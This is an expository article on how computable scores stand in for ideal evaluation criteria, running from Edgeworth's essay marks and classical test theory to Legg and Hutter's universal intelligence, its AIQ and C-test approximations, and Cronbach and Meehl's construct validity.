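# Computable scores for ideal evaluation criteria, and how to test whether they track the ideal

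## Ideal criteria, computable scores and the gap between them

An evaluation criterion is a standard for judging how good something is, such as a school essay or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. People can often state a criterion clearly but have no way to apply it, so they use a procedure they can carry out to produce a numerical score. The *ideal criterion* is the standard they would apply if computation, cost and missing knowledge were no obstacle. The *protocol* is the full procedure that produces the score, consisting of the tasks, test conditions, scoring rule and averaging method. Most of the theory of how well such scores can replace ideal criteria comes from psychology, statistics and the philosophy of measurement. AI researchers now apply it to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which they compare models.

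### An essay and its true mark

Suppose the ideal score for an essay is the average verdict of all competent readers, each with unlimited time. A school that needs marks by Friday hires two raters, gives them a rubric (a list of qualities with points for each) and averages their totals. The school's score replaces all readers with two, unlimited time with a few minutes, and a verdict on the whole essay with a sum of points. Hiring more raters reduces the error from having only two, but it doesn't correct a rubric that awards no points for originality.

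Work by the economist Francis Edgeworth shows how large the shortage of readers can be. His *Problems in Probabilities* (1890) defined the "true mark" of a piece of work as the mean mark from an indefinitely large number of equally competent examiners. He then compared two examiners' marks on 400 English compositions, where the average mark was 227. One examiner was more generous by about 20 marks throughout, and Edgeworth subtracted this difference because it does not affect the order of the candidates. The typical remaining gap between the two marks on an essay (the root of the mean squared difference) was 64, or 28% of the average mark. If the examiners erred independently and by similar amounts, each was typically about 45 marks from the true mark, and the average of their two marks was typically about 32 from it. Reducing the typical error of the average to 5 marks would take about 80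 examiners per essay.

Averaging only removes errors that differ from reader to reader. Edgeworth asked 96 people to guess his weight, and the mean guess matched the true figure of 10 stone 11 pounds. He also asked 80 people how many five-pound notes weigh as much as a sovereign, a gold coin. Their median answer was about 50, and the right answer is 6. Whether a shared preference counts as an error in essay marking depends on the ideal. A preference for ornate prose is part of the ideal as defined if all competent readers would still hold it after unlimited reflection. If they hold it only when they are in a hurry, it is an error, and averaging the marks of 80 hurried examiners will not remove it.

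### Three reasons an ideal is out of reach

Some ideal criteria cannot be computed. For example, "this program eventually stops, whatever input it receives" is a clear standard for software, but no algorithm can decide it for every program, however fast the machine. This result goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. A tester can prove the property for particular programs, or run each program up to a time limit and accept that one still running at the end may be slow rather than stuck.

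Other ideals could be measured, but doing so would take too much time or money. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of vocabulary, defined as the number of words in an unabridged dictionary that a person recognises. Such a dictionary can hold more than 500,000 words, so at five seconds a word the full test would take about 700 hours. A random sample of 400 words estimates the share that the person knows with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. The size of the error is known because the tester samples at random from the list that defines the ideal. The essay mostly belongs in this group too. A school could pay 80 examiners to mark a handful of essays and check how closely the two-rater marks agree with theirs. The two-rater mark is then a *proxy score*, and the panel's average is the more trusted *reference score*.

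A computable score is hardest to validate when the ideal depends on an answer nobody has yet. The accuracy of a 2040 forecast, for example, is simple to define, but no one can measure it until 2040. With other ideals, such as whether a proposed explanation of a puzzling phenomenon is right, we may never learn the answer. Until the answer is known, the evaluator has no reference score.

### From a broad concept to a score

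The political scientists Adcock and Collier, in *Measurement Validity* (2001), separated disputes about a concept from disputes about its measurement. Their framework has four levels: a broad concept with all its competing meanings, a precise definition, an instrument, and the scores. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same levels to AI. Their main example starts with the broad concept of "demeaning text", meaning text that demeans social groups. Before turning to an instrument, they make the concept precise by choosing which groups to consider and a set of linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The definition also needs a rule for combining the patterns, which here is to add up their occurrences.

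Researchers build an instrument only after they have defined the concept. This step, called *operationalisation*, turns the concept into a procedure that assigns numbers. Somebody has to find the patterns in a system's outputs, and Wallach and colleagues consider sociolinguists, members of the groups and paid crowdworkers, each with different strengths and costs. The annotators need guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot study to find out where they disagree. Applying the procedure to a sample of outputs gives the scores, which may lead the researchers to revise the instrument or the definition.

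Psychologists use the word *construct* for an attribute, such as reasoning ability, that a tester wants to measure but cannot observe directly. An ideal criterion corresponds to the precise definition of a construct. A critic who objects that an essay mark ignores originality may mean that the definition leaves it out, or that the definition includes it but the rubric does not. Rewriting the rubric fixes only the second fault. Wallach and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a colleague points out that the chosen linguistic patterns miss common slurs, a problem that training the annotators better would not fix.

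Many AI benchmarks don't define the concept they measure, according to Wallach and colleagues. They observe that MATH and FrontierMath both count as tests of mathematical reasoning, though MATH starts from problem-solving ability and FrontierMath starts from AI's potential contribution to mathematical research. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two tests for stereotypes, left crowdworkers to decide whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Without a settled definition, it is hard to say what would make a score wrong.

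### Where approximation enters

The gap between the ideal and the score can first appear in the definition. When Wallach and colleagues restrict their example to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, the score excludes every other group. Small technical decisions can also exclude cases. For example, measuring how often a model reproduces its training data requires choosing whether a match must be at least 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) long or at least 50.

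The tasks chosen next may represent the definition badly. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reviews the testing of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. It cites an examination of ten agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. In one set of airline-booking tasks, agents that did nothing passed 38%.

Test conditions also add error to scores. Testing with real customers is slow and expensive, so many agent benchmarks have a language model play the customer. Caban reports an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues on retail tasks, in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real people, the simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Because the bias changes direction with task difficulty, subtracting a fixed amount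 would not correct it.

A formula alone does not identify a score, because the choice of cutoff and the method of averaging can change the ranking it produces. Pang and Zhao (2026), in *From Formulas to Protocols*, studied programs that mark which pixels of an image belong to a target, with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A common score divides the area that the marked region shares with the true region by the total area that the two cover. Pang and Zhao applied this formula to four types of artificial prediction for 300 target shapes. When they counted pixels with confidence above 0.5, the low-confidence type came last, at 0.380. With a cutoff of 0.25, it came first, at 0.792, and three of the six pairwise orderings among the four types reversed. Four reversed when they chose the best cutoff for each image and then averaged the scores. The four types differ in exactly the properties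 that cutoffs are sensitive to, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often published rankings would flip.

Caban proposes that the fractions of valid signal preserved at each stage multiply. In his illustration, task generation preserves 70%, simulation 80% and judging 75%, which leaves at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42%. He presents the inequality as a heuristic, not a theorem, and could not quantify the judging stage for any benchmark he applied it to.

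### Correlation and reliability

Evidence that a score follows something else usually takes the form of a correlation. The Pearson correlation divides the covariance of two variables by the product of their standard deviations:

r = cov(X, Y) / (σX σY)

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 only if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it reaches 1 whenever the two orders agree. Suppose four essays have ideal marks of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and a protocol gives them 10, 20, 30 and 100. The Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is about 0.89. Comparisons of benchmarks often use the Spearman correlation. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses it for 53 models on 56 benchmarks.

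*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurement of the same thing gives the same score. *Construct validity*, or validity for short, is the degree to which scores measure the construct that their users take them to measure. Classical test theory makes reliability exact. It splits an observed score x into a true score t, the average over endless repetitions, and a random error e that averages zero. Provided that the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances add, and reliability is the share of observed variance that comes from true scores:

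σx² = σt² + σe², reliability = σt² / σx²

This share also equals the correlation between two parallel tests, meaning tests with the same true scores and equally large, independent errors, so we can estimate reliability without knowing the true scores. The Spearman–Brown formula shows how reliability rises with more raters. If one rater has reliability r, the average of n comparable raters has reliability nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). When r is 0.5, averaging two raters gives a reliability of 0.67, four gives 0.80 and ten gives 0.91.

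A score can be highly reliable and still wrong. The textbook chapter warns that a true score in this sense is not "Platonic Truth" when errors lean in one direction, and Edgeworth's sovereign is an example. Caban makes the same objection to panels of judges who agree perfectly about an agent's conversations with an unrealistic simulated customer. Papers often don't report even reliability. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. He selected the papers to cover known problems, so the proportion in the whole field could well differ.

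### What a scale allows one to claim

A correlation also does not establish what the numbers mean. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by how much their numbers can be changed without losing any information. Scales that allow fewer such changes support more claims.

| Scale | Permitted change of numbers | Claim it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Same or different | Numbers on football shirts |
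| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | More or less | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Equal differences | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Ratios, such as "twice as much" | Length |

Averaging rubric levels requires more than an ordinal scale. If one essay receives levels 2 and 5 from its raters and another receives 3 and 3, the first has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. Renaming levels 1 to 5 as 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8 keeps their order, but the first essay then averages 5 and the second 6. If the levels indicate only order, neither result is more correct than the other. The share of tasks solved is a ratio scale when used as a count, so 80% is twice 40%, but it may be only ordinal as a measure of ability, because nothing guarantees that solving the second half of the tasks requires as much additional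 ability as solving the first.

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates Stevens's principle as a rule to use only statistics that survive a change between equally legitimate scales. Stevens was less strict in practice. He conceded that means of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results and thought that outlawing them would serve no good purpose. Oddly, he also classed rank correlation as a statistic for interval scales, although it survives every order-preserving change of the original scores. Velleman and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* objects to using Stevens's typology to dictate which analyses are legitimate, and says that this ignores early criticism and later developments in data analysis. The typology works better as a check on conclusions. For example, a claim that one model is "twice as capable" as another needs a reason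 to believe that capability is being measured on a ratio scale.

### Two limits on what a correlation can show

Charles Spearman showed in 1904 that random error hides part of a real relationship. Independent errors add nothing to the covariance of two scores, but they do increase the variance of each, so the observed correlation shrinks:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

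The true correlation cannot exceed 1, so if the errors in the proxy and reference scores are independent, the ceiling on their observed correlation is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.64, the ceiling is √0.5184 = 0.72. An observed correlation of 0.72 may therefore reflect a perfect true correlation weakened by noise, and an observed 0.60 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.60 / 0.72, or about 0.83. If both scores reward long essays by mistake, their errors are not independent, and the shared error can push the observed correlation above the ceiling.

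The other limit is that positive correlation is not transitive. Often nobody can compare a score with the ideal, so researchers compare it with a stand-in, such as a quick expert verdict, and trust that the stand-in correlates with the ideal. Even if both correlations are positive, the score can correlate negatively with the ideal. Good Morning America's website describes an example from Langford, Schwertman and Owens (2001) in which New York Yankees batters' triples correlated positively with their base hits, and base hits with home runs, yet players with more triples tended to hit fewer home runs.

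The LessWrong post *When is correlation transitive* derives the exact range. Let the score correlate a with the stand-in, and the stand-in b with the ideal. Rescale all three to mean 0 and variance 1. The score is then a times the stand-in plus a remainder, and the ideal is b times the stand-in plus another remainder, where neither remainder correlates with the stand-in. The known correlations say nothing about how the remainders relate to each other. They may agree completely or be exact opposites, so the correlation between score and ideal can lie anywhere in this range:

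ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For a = b = 0.7 this is 0.49 ± 0.51, a range of −0.02 to 1. Suppose, for example, that a quick verdict on an essay reflects length and quality of argument in equal parts, and that the two are unrelated across essays. A score that only counts words then correlates 0.71 with the quick verdict, and so does an ideal that consists purely of quality of argument, but the correlation between the word count and the ideal is zero.

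*Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) calculates how strong two correlations must be to guarantee a given minimum for the third. When the two are equal, the minimum is 2a² − 1, so guaranteeing 0.5 requires about 0.87 on each link. The LessWrong post also proves that the product ab is the average result if one draws the variables at random, with every direction equally likely. Evaluators do not draw their scores at random, and knowing why two measures correlate is more useful than this average. If one reads Caban's percentages as correlations, the range of possible values also counts against his inequality, which treats the product as a maximum. The product is in the middle of the range, and two links of 0.7 are compatible with a perfect correlation between the ends.

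### Five views of what makes a score valid

Researchers disagree about what a valid score needs beyond correlations. Some want an exact formal definition of the ideal before any testing begins, and judge a test by how closely it approximates that definition. In a long tradition in psychology, researchers judge validity by whether scores relate to other measures as expected, agreeing with related measures and diverging from unrelated ones. Defenders of a causal view require that the attribute being measured exists and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Others hold that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a test, and that each step from score to conclusion needs its own justification. The least demanding view requires only stable rankings and successful predictions, and leaves open what the score measures.

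## Defining the ideal exactly first: universal intelligence and its computable tests

If the ideal is defined by an exact formula, a tester can list everything the test leaves out. Each shortcut replaces a particular term, and researchers can study the error that the replacement adds. Without such a definition, a tester and a critic can argue endlessly about what the score misses. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) use an analogy with randomness to argue for defining the ideal before designing tests. Statisticians check a sequence for randomness with a battery of tests, but someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passes them all. If passing the battery were the definition, that sequence would count as random. Mathematicians therefore define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity at all. Nobody can check for every regularity, so the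 batteries give only partial evidence. Legg and Hutter wanted intelligence to have an exact definition too, with practical tests providing partial evidence of it.

### The formula

From a survey of some 70 informal definitions, Legg and Hutter arrived at the idea that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

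Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ if the interaction never ends. The sum covers every environment whose total reward never exceeds 1 and whose behaviour, including any probabilities, a computer program can reproduce. V therefore lies between 0 and 1.

K(μ), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ on a fixed general-purpose computer called the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while most strings of a trillion coin flips have no program much shorter than themselves. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

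The weights cannot all be equal, because infinitely many equal weights would not have a finite sum. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that IQ tests already reward its use. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 if the rule is 2k. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but continues with 58, which an examiner would mark wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

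Here is a toy version with three environments, two agents and invented numbers:

| Environment | K | Weight | Reward of a simple learner | Reward of a chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons always pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Switching buttons pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 8 | 1/256 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.325. The chess program, which presses buttons at random, scores 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.0039, or about 0.191. Legg and Hutter likewise consider the universal intelligence of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue very low because it can only play chess. An exact definition also lets a tester calculate how much an omitted environment could change a score without running it. No agent can earn more than 1 in any environment, so leaving chess out of this toy example changes a score by at most 1/256.

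### Why nobody can compute it

No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity would be below a million bits, which is a contradiction. Researchers can still approach K from above. As *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) explains, they can run all possible programs in parallel and keep the shortest one that has produced the string so far. In general, they can't tell whether a shorter one will still turn up.

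*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) describes further obstacles. The formula contains two infinite sums, one over environments and one over the steps of each interaction. It also ignores running time. An environment with a short program may take days to respond to a single action, which makes it useless in a test. The agent's speed does not count either, so an agent that needs a century for each good move scores as well as one that needs a second. Legg and Hutter accept this, saying they would not care if an agent worked from an absurdly large table of precomputed answers, as long as it succeeded.

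Some objections concern the ideal itself, so they would apply even to a perfect approximation of it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less carry about 95% of the weight, so a genius who is bad at simple things would score badly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet those at or below 100 almost completely determine the score. Complexity also differs from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that has an intricate structure but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

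### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turns the formula into a test that runs on ordinary computers, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test avoids computing K by drawing programs at random. If a coin flip decides each bit until the program is complete, a particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). Short programs therefore come up more often, so a plain average of the agent's rewards over many random programs needs no further weights.

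This changes the ideal slightly, because every program that generates an environment now adds to that environment's weight, not only the shortest one. It also means that Legg and Veness do not find the complexity of the environments they use, which saves a great deal of computing. They note that finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program for an earlier test, the C-test, took more than two trillion program runs.

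Their reference machine is BF, a programming language with eight symbols. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol. In each round, the program can read the agent's past actions. Its first output symbol becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the second becomes the observation.

Some random programs never stop, and no method can identify all of them in advance. Legg and Veness allowed 1,000 computing steps per round and discarded the roughly 10% of programs that exceeded this limit. They also discarded programs missing either a read or a write instruction. No general method can check whether a program keeps its total reward below 1, so they limited each reward and used a fixed number of rounds instead of an endless interaction. The first bit of each program determines whether all its rewards change sign, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

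An average over random programs is noisy, and Legg and Veness used several techniques to reduce the noise:

- They sorted programs into groups by length and by the symbol patterns they contain, and drew more from the groups that contributed most to the uncertainty. This made the test roughly four times as efficient.
- They compared agents on the same programs, so that neither benefited from an easier draw.
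- They ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that lucky results tended to cancel out. For most agents this gained less than a factor of 1.5.

They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 programs. With 100,000 rounds per program, the agent that acts at random came last. Next was Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations. Above it came Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ), three versions of Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation. First was MC-AIXI, which approximates AIXI, the uncomputable agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. Legg and Veness had expected exactly this order, and they treated it as their main check. They also varied the settings:

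| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer rounds per program | Scores fell, and only MC-AIXI changed its rank |
| 2, 10 or 20 tape symbols instead of 5 | Slower learning, similar results |
| Observation before reward on the tape | Similar results |
| Higher computing limit | No measurable effect |
| More search effort for MC-AIXI | Higher score |

The expected order is fairly weak evidence for the test, because many other collections of learning tasks would probably rank these agents the same way. A wrong order would still have been alarming, since Q(λ) includes Q(0) as a special case and should do at least as well with the best settings. Legg and Veness themselves say that an experiment can confirm only that the theory behaves as expected when suitably approximated, not that an intelligence test is correct.

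### The C-test and the anytime test

The C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998, looks much more like an IQ test. It consists of letter series of known complexity. The series a, d, g, j has complexity 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has complexity 12. It interleaves a, z, y, x with a, c, e, so the next letter is g.

Complexity here means Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

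Kt(x) = the minimum of length(p) + log₂ time(p), over all programs p that print x

Unlike K, Kt is computable. Once a tester has found a program with a total of 20 bits, a better one cannot be longer than 20 bits or run for more than 2²⁰ steps, about a million, so the search ends.

Each item must also have only one reasonable answer. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives the series a, b, b, c, c as an example that fails this requirement. The rule "nth letter n times" continues it with c, while "one a, then each letter twice" continues it with d, and the two rules are about equally long.

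Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report that people's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on a classical IQ test. But they concluded that the C-test perhaps covers only part of intelligence, because Sanghi and Dowe had shown in 2003 that specialised programs could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests. People who do well on letter series tend to have other abilities too, but a program written for letter series may have no others. Legg and Hutter also criticise the C-test as passive because the test-taker never has to explore or act.

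Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore designed the *anytime test*, an interactive test for agents of any ability and speed, which an examiner can stop at any moment. They favour environments in which random actions earn zero on average and in which the agent can always still influence its rewards. The test starts at complexity 1 with a time slot of one microsecond, and then repeats three steps:

1. Choose an unused environment at the current level of complexity.
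2. Let the agent act until the time slot ends, and record its average reward, between −1 and 1.
3. Multiply the complexity by 1 + reward/2 and the time slot by 1.5.

The score is the mean of the recorded rewards. An agent that averages 0.4 at complexity 10 moves up to 12, and one that averages −0.4 moves down to 8. The time slot reaches about one second after 34 rounds, so slow agents soon get the time they need. An agent could fail on purpose to return to easy environments, but doing so would lower its score.

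### When people did no better than Q-learning

The anYnt project tried a simplified version of such a test on people and programs. Legg and Veness describe the set-up that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used in 2011, in which each environment had three, six or nine randomly connected states and the rewards followed a fixed random path through them. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing its description with the file compressor gzip. People did no better than a simple form of Q-learning.

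Hardly anyone thinks that people and a table of reward estimates are equally intelligent, so the result counts against the test as a measure of general intelligence. The cause is less clear, but Legg and Veness suspect the problem lies in the environments, whose simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. These environments also no longer came from random programs on a universal machine, so the test departed somewhat from the formula.

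The definition could also be at fault. Legg and Hutter had already wondered in 2007 whether people have much universal intelligence compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain specialises in information from the human senses. If people don't, the test could have been accurate, and the mistake would be to call the quantity "intelligence". But anyone who counts the expected order of six programs as evidence for AIQ should also count the unexpected tie between people and Q-learning as evidence against a test built on the same idea.

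### The choice of reference machine

Switching the reference machine changes the complexity K of every string by at most a constant, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a translation program of some fixed length c. But a difference of c bits changes a weight in the formula by a factor of 2^c, which is 1,024 for 10 bits. If the reference machine in the toy example has chess built in, so that chess has a complexity of 1 bit and the two button games have 4 and 5 bits, the learner's score becomes 0.081 and the chess program's becomes 0.547.

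Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any strategy a program can carry out, even doing nothing, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They construct an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments while the agent follows the strategy, but gives no reward forever once the agent departs from it. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight, so an agent that departs from the strategy loses nearly all of its expected future reward.

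AIXI, the supposed ideal, can also score close to 0. Leike and Hutter construct a measure under which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever, so other agents score close to 1. They conclude that universal intelligence, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would rule these machines out. Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but Leike and Hutter note that the distribution he was looking for does not exist. One could also require that the machine and some standard machine can simulate each other with short programs, but this leaves open which machine is the standard and may not exclude the bad ones. Leike and Hutter's machine can make an optimal agent follow a prescribed strategy until the agent's expected reward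 falls below 0.001, yet it needs only 10 extra bits to simulate the original machine.

Legg and Veness reply that a fairly simple, ordinary machine may work well even if pathological ones exist. BF was the first and only one they tried, so they have some hope that it is not special. Their variations provide little evidence for this, because a BF tape with 10 symbols is still BF. They acknowledge that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. The C-test is partly protected because it requires a single reasonable answer, and a rule that is much shorter than its rivals on one machine will often be shorter on another.

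Hernández-Orallo's 2026 test, C-test ONE, instead uses a reference machine chosen for its resemblance to human culture. The machine is a language model, and its programs are descriptions in ordinary language, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The length of a description in bits is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to it after reading the visible part of the series. Kt is estimated by adding this length to the logarithm of the number of tokens the model uses to produce the continuation. Another language model searches for short descriptions but may miss the shortest one, so the estimates are upper bounds.

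With the small model Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 51 of 151 generated items passed all the checks. Twelve models attempted them, and the Spearman correlation between Kt and success was −0.79. Using only the improbability of the visible series gave −0.68, so searching for a short rule improves the prediction. Leaving running time out of Kt made almost no difference, giving −0.78. Hernández-Orallo defines a model's ability as the difficulty at which a fitted curve predicts 50% success. Ability correlated at 0.76 with the research group Epoch AI's index of general capability, for the ten models that also appear in that index.

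Hernández-Orallo repeated the procedure with other reference machines, so the objection can be checked directly. His fitted curves imply an ability of about 160 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, and about 152 bits with Phi-4, a model from a different family. For the much weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures are about 77 and 98 bits. The twelve models rank in a broadly similar order on both machines, but the ratios between their abilities differ. GPT-5.6 Sol has 2.1 times the ability of Flash-Lite with Qwen3-14B and 1.5 times with Phi-4.

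Some of this may be sampling error, since the machines approved different sets of items, 51 for Qwen3-14B and 38 for Phi-4. Still, although Hernández-Orallo presents the bits as a ratio scale, a claim such as "twice as able" seems to hold only relative to a particular reference machine. That machine also has to be good enough to approve hard items. The smaller Qwen3-8B approved only 32, and even the hardest was too easy to show where GPT-5.6 Sol begins to fail.

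### Starting from existing tests

*The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* (Pereyda and Holder, 2025) shares its initials with Legg and Veness's test but does not use random programs. Pereyda and Holder object that such programs need not relate to real problems, that random sampling rarely produces complex ones, and that we can learn little about a system's strengths from its result on any single program. The ARC puzzles, which are based on François Chollet's definition of intelligence, also avoid random programs, since people designed most of the puzzles by hand.

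Pereyda and Holder place existing tests in a space according to their complexity and dissimilarity. A system's score is the volume the tests enclose, reduced according to how badly the system performs on each test. Near-copies of a test add little to the score because they lie close together in the space.

The ideal complexity of a test is the description length of the smallest system that reaches a given performance, averaged over all performance levels from 0 to 1. If a 10-bit system can reach any level up to 0.5 and higher levels require 30 bits, the complexity is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20. This avoids one objection to K, because an intricate environment that always gives the maximum reward now counts as simple.

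Finding the smallest system is not practical either, so Pereyda and Holder substitute computable estimates, including one based on entropy. They recommend using the same general architecture for the baseline system across tests, and warn that a bad baseline could make the measurements highly inaccurate. Their framework does not need a reference machine to weight environments, but its scores depend on the evaluator's choice of baseline and tests.

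## Validity as fit within a web of related measures

Legg and Hutter could write down a formula for their ideal, but nobody has a formula for anxiety or honesty. One alternative is to define such a concept by the procedure used to measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed this for the concepts of physics in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), and many psychologists adopted the idea under the name *operationalism*. Cronbach and Meehl developed their account of validity, in which a test has to fit into a web of expected relations, in response to operationalism's failure.

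### When the procedure is the definition

Bridgman held that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". He wanted to protect physics from words that nobody could apply. Physicists had long called distant events "simultaneous" without specifying how to establish that they were, and they had to change the concept because of Einstein's theory of relativity.

Bridgman's main example was length. A builder measures a house by laying a rod along it end over end. A surveyor measures one base line this way and calculates the other distances from the angles between beams of light. Bridgman considered these two concepts, tactual length and optical length. He accepted the use of one name for both as a convenience, because nobody had detected a numerical difference between the results.

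The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that operationalism rules out asking whether a procedure is valid, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts. If anxiety is defined as the score on a certain questionnaire, the questionnaire cannot measure anxiety badly. A second questionnaire would define a second kind of anxiety, so if the two disagreed, neither would be wrong. Similarly, if a school defined essay quality as the total from its own rubric, no critic could object that the rubric ignores originality.

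Agreement between two measures means little unless some concept connects them. The commentary *Operationism again* gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37. The philosopher Carl Hempel argued that operationalism would multiply concepts of length and temperature without end, whereas science aims for a simple and unified account. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his statement about synonymy went too far when taken out of context.

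### Meaning from a network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* for testers who have no fully trusted criterion to predict and no agreed list of content to sample from. In their example, some psychologists equated hunger with the time since an animal last ate. A theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues will reject this definition because it ignores how much energy the animal has used. The theorist can make this objection only because "hunger" is already connected to other things, such as energy use.

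Cronbach and Meehl call the system of such connections a *nomological network*. Its laws may relate observations to each other, constructs to observations, or constructs to other constructs, and they may be statistical. At least some must involve observations, or nobody could test the network. We say what a construct is by stating the laws in which it occurs, and we validate a test by checking whether its scores behave as those laws predict.

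They illustrate this with an invented test, X, that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety:

| Compared with scores on X | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Sweating palms after news of a failed psychology exam | 0.50 |
| Fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness | 0.45 |
| Loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks | 0.55 |
| An existing anxiety scale | 0.68 |
| Social class, vocational aim, value orientation | Negligible |

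The first row alone would also fit a test of academic ambition, since ambitious students may sweat over a failed exam too. But if X measured ambition, it should correlate with measures such as vocational aim, and it doesn't. The negligible correlations therefore support the intended interpretation as much as the high ones do. Varied predictions also provide stronger support than similar ones, because a rival interpretation has to explain all of them.

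A test's correlation with a related measure can be too high. Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an intelligence test item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren, because intelligence should differ between children of the same age. They also doubted that a single coefficient could usually express construct validity, but they showed how to put bounds on the share of a test's reliable variance that reflects the construct. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity, and at most 84% reflects it. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory problem that requires invention, a tentative lower bound is 0.60², or 36%. The lower bound is less certain than the upper one because the test and the laboratory problem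 may share something other than creativity.

A measure in a network can also become more trusted than the standard that first justified it. People originally accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt. They then found that different observers got the same readings, that samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading, and that the kinetic theory of heat could explain why mercury expands. Today, when a person disagrees with a thermometer, we presume the person is mistaken. An operationalist would see this as only a switch from one concept to another, and so could not say that the thermometer measures temperature better than a hand does.

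### What to revise when a prediction fails

Suppose a tester predicts that patients awaiting surgery will score higher than other people on X, a proposed measure of anxiety, but they don't. Cronbach and Meehl distinguish three explanations. X may not measure anxiety. The theory may be wrong, perhaps because surgery causes a passing fear without changing a person's general proneness to anxiety. Or the experiment may have been a poor test, for example because the hospital had given the patients sedatives. The prediction follows from several assumptions together, so its failure does not show which one is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

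When a test's results conflict with the theory behind it, earlier evidence can show which one to change. The tester should give up the test if many different experiments support the theory, but revise the theory if the test has the better record. Cronbach and Meehl thought that most cases in psychology fell somewhere in between, so the tester has to guess where further work will be most productive.

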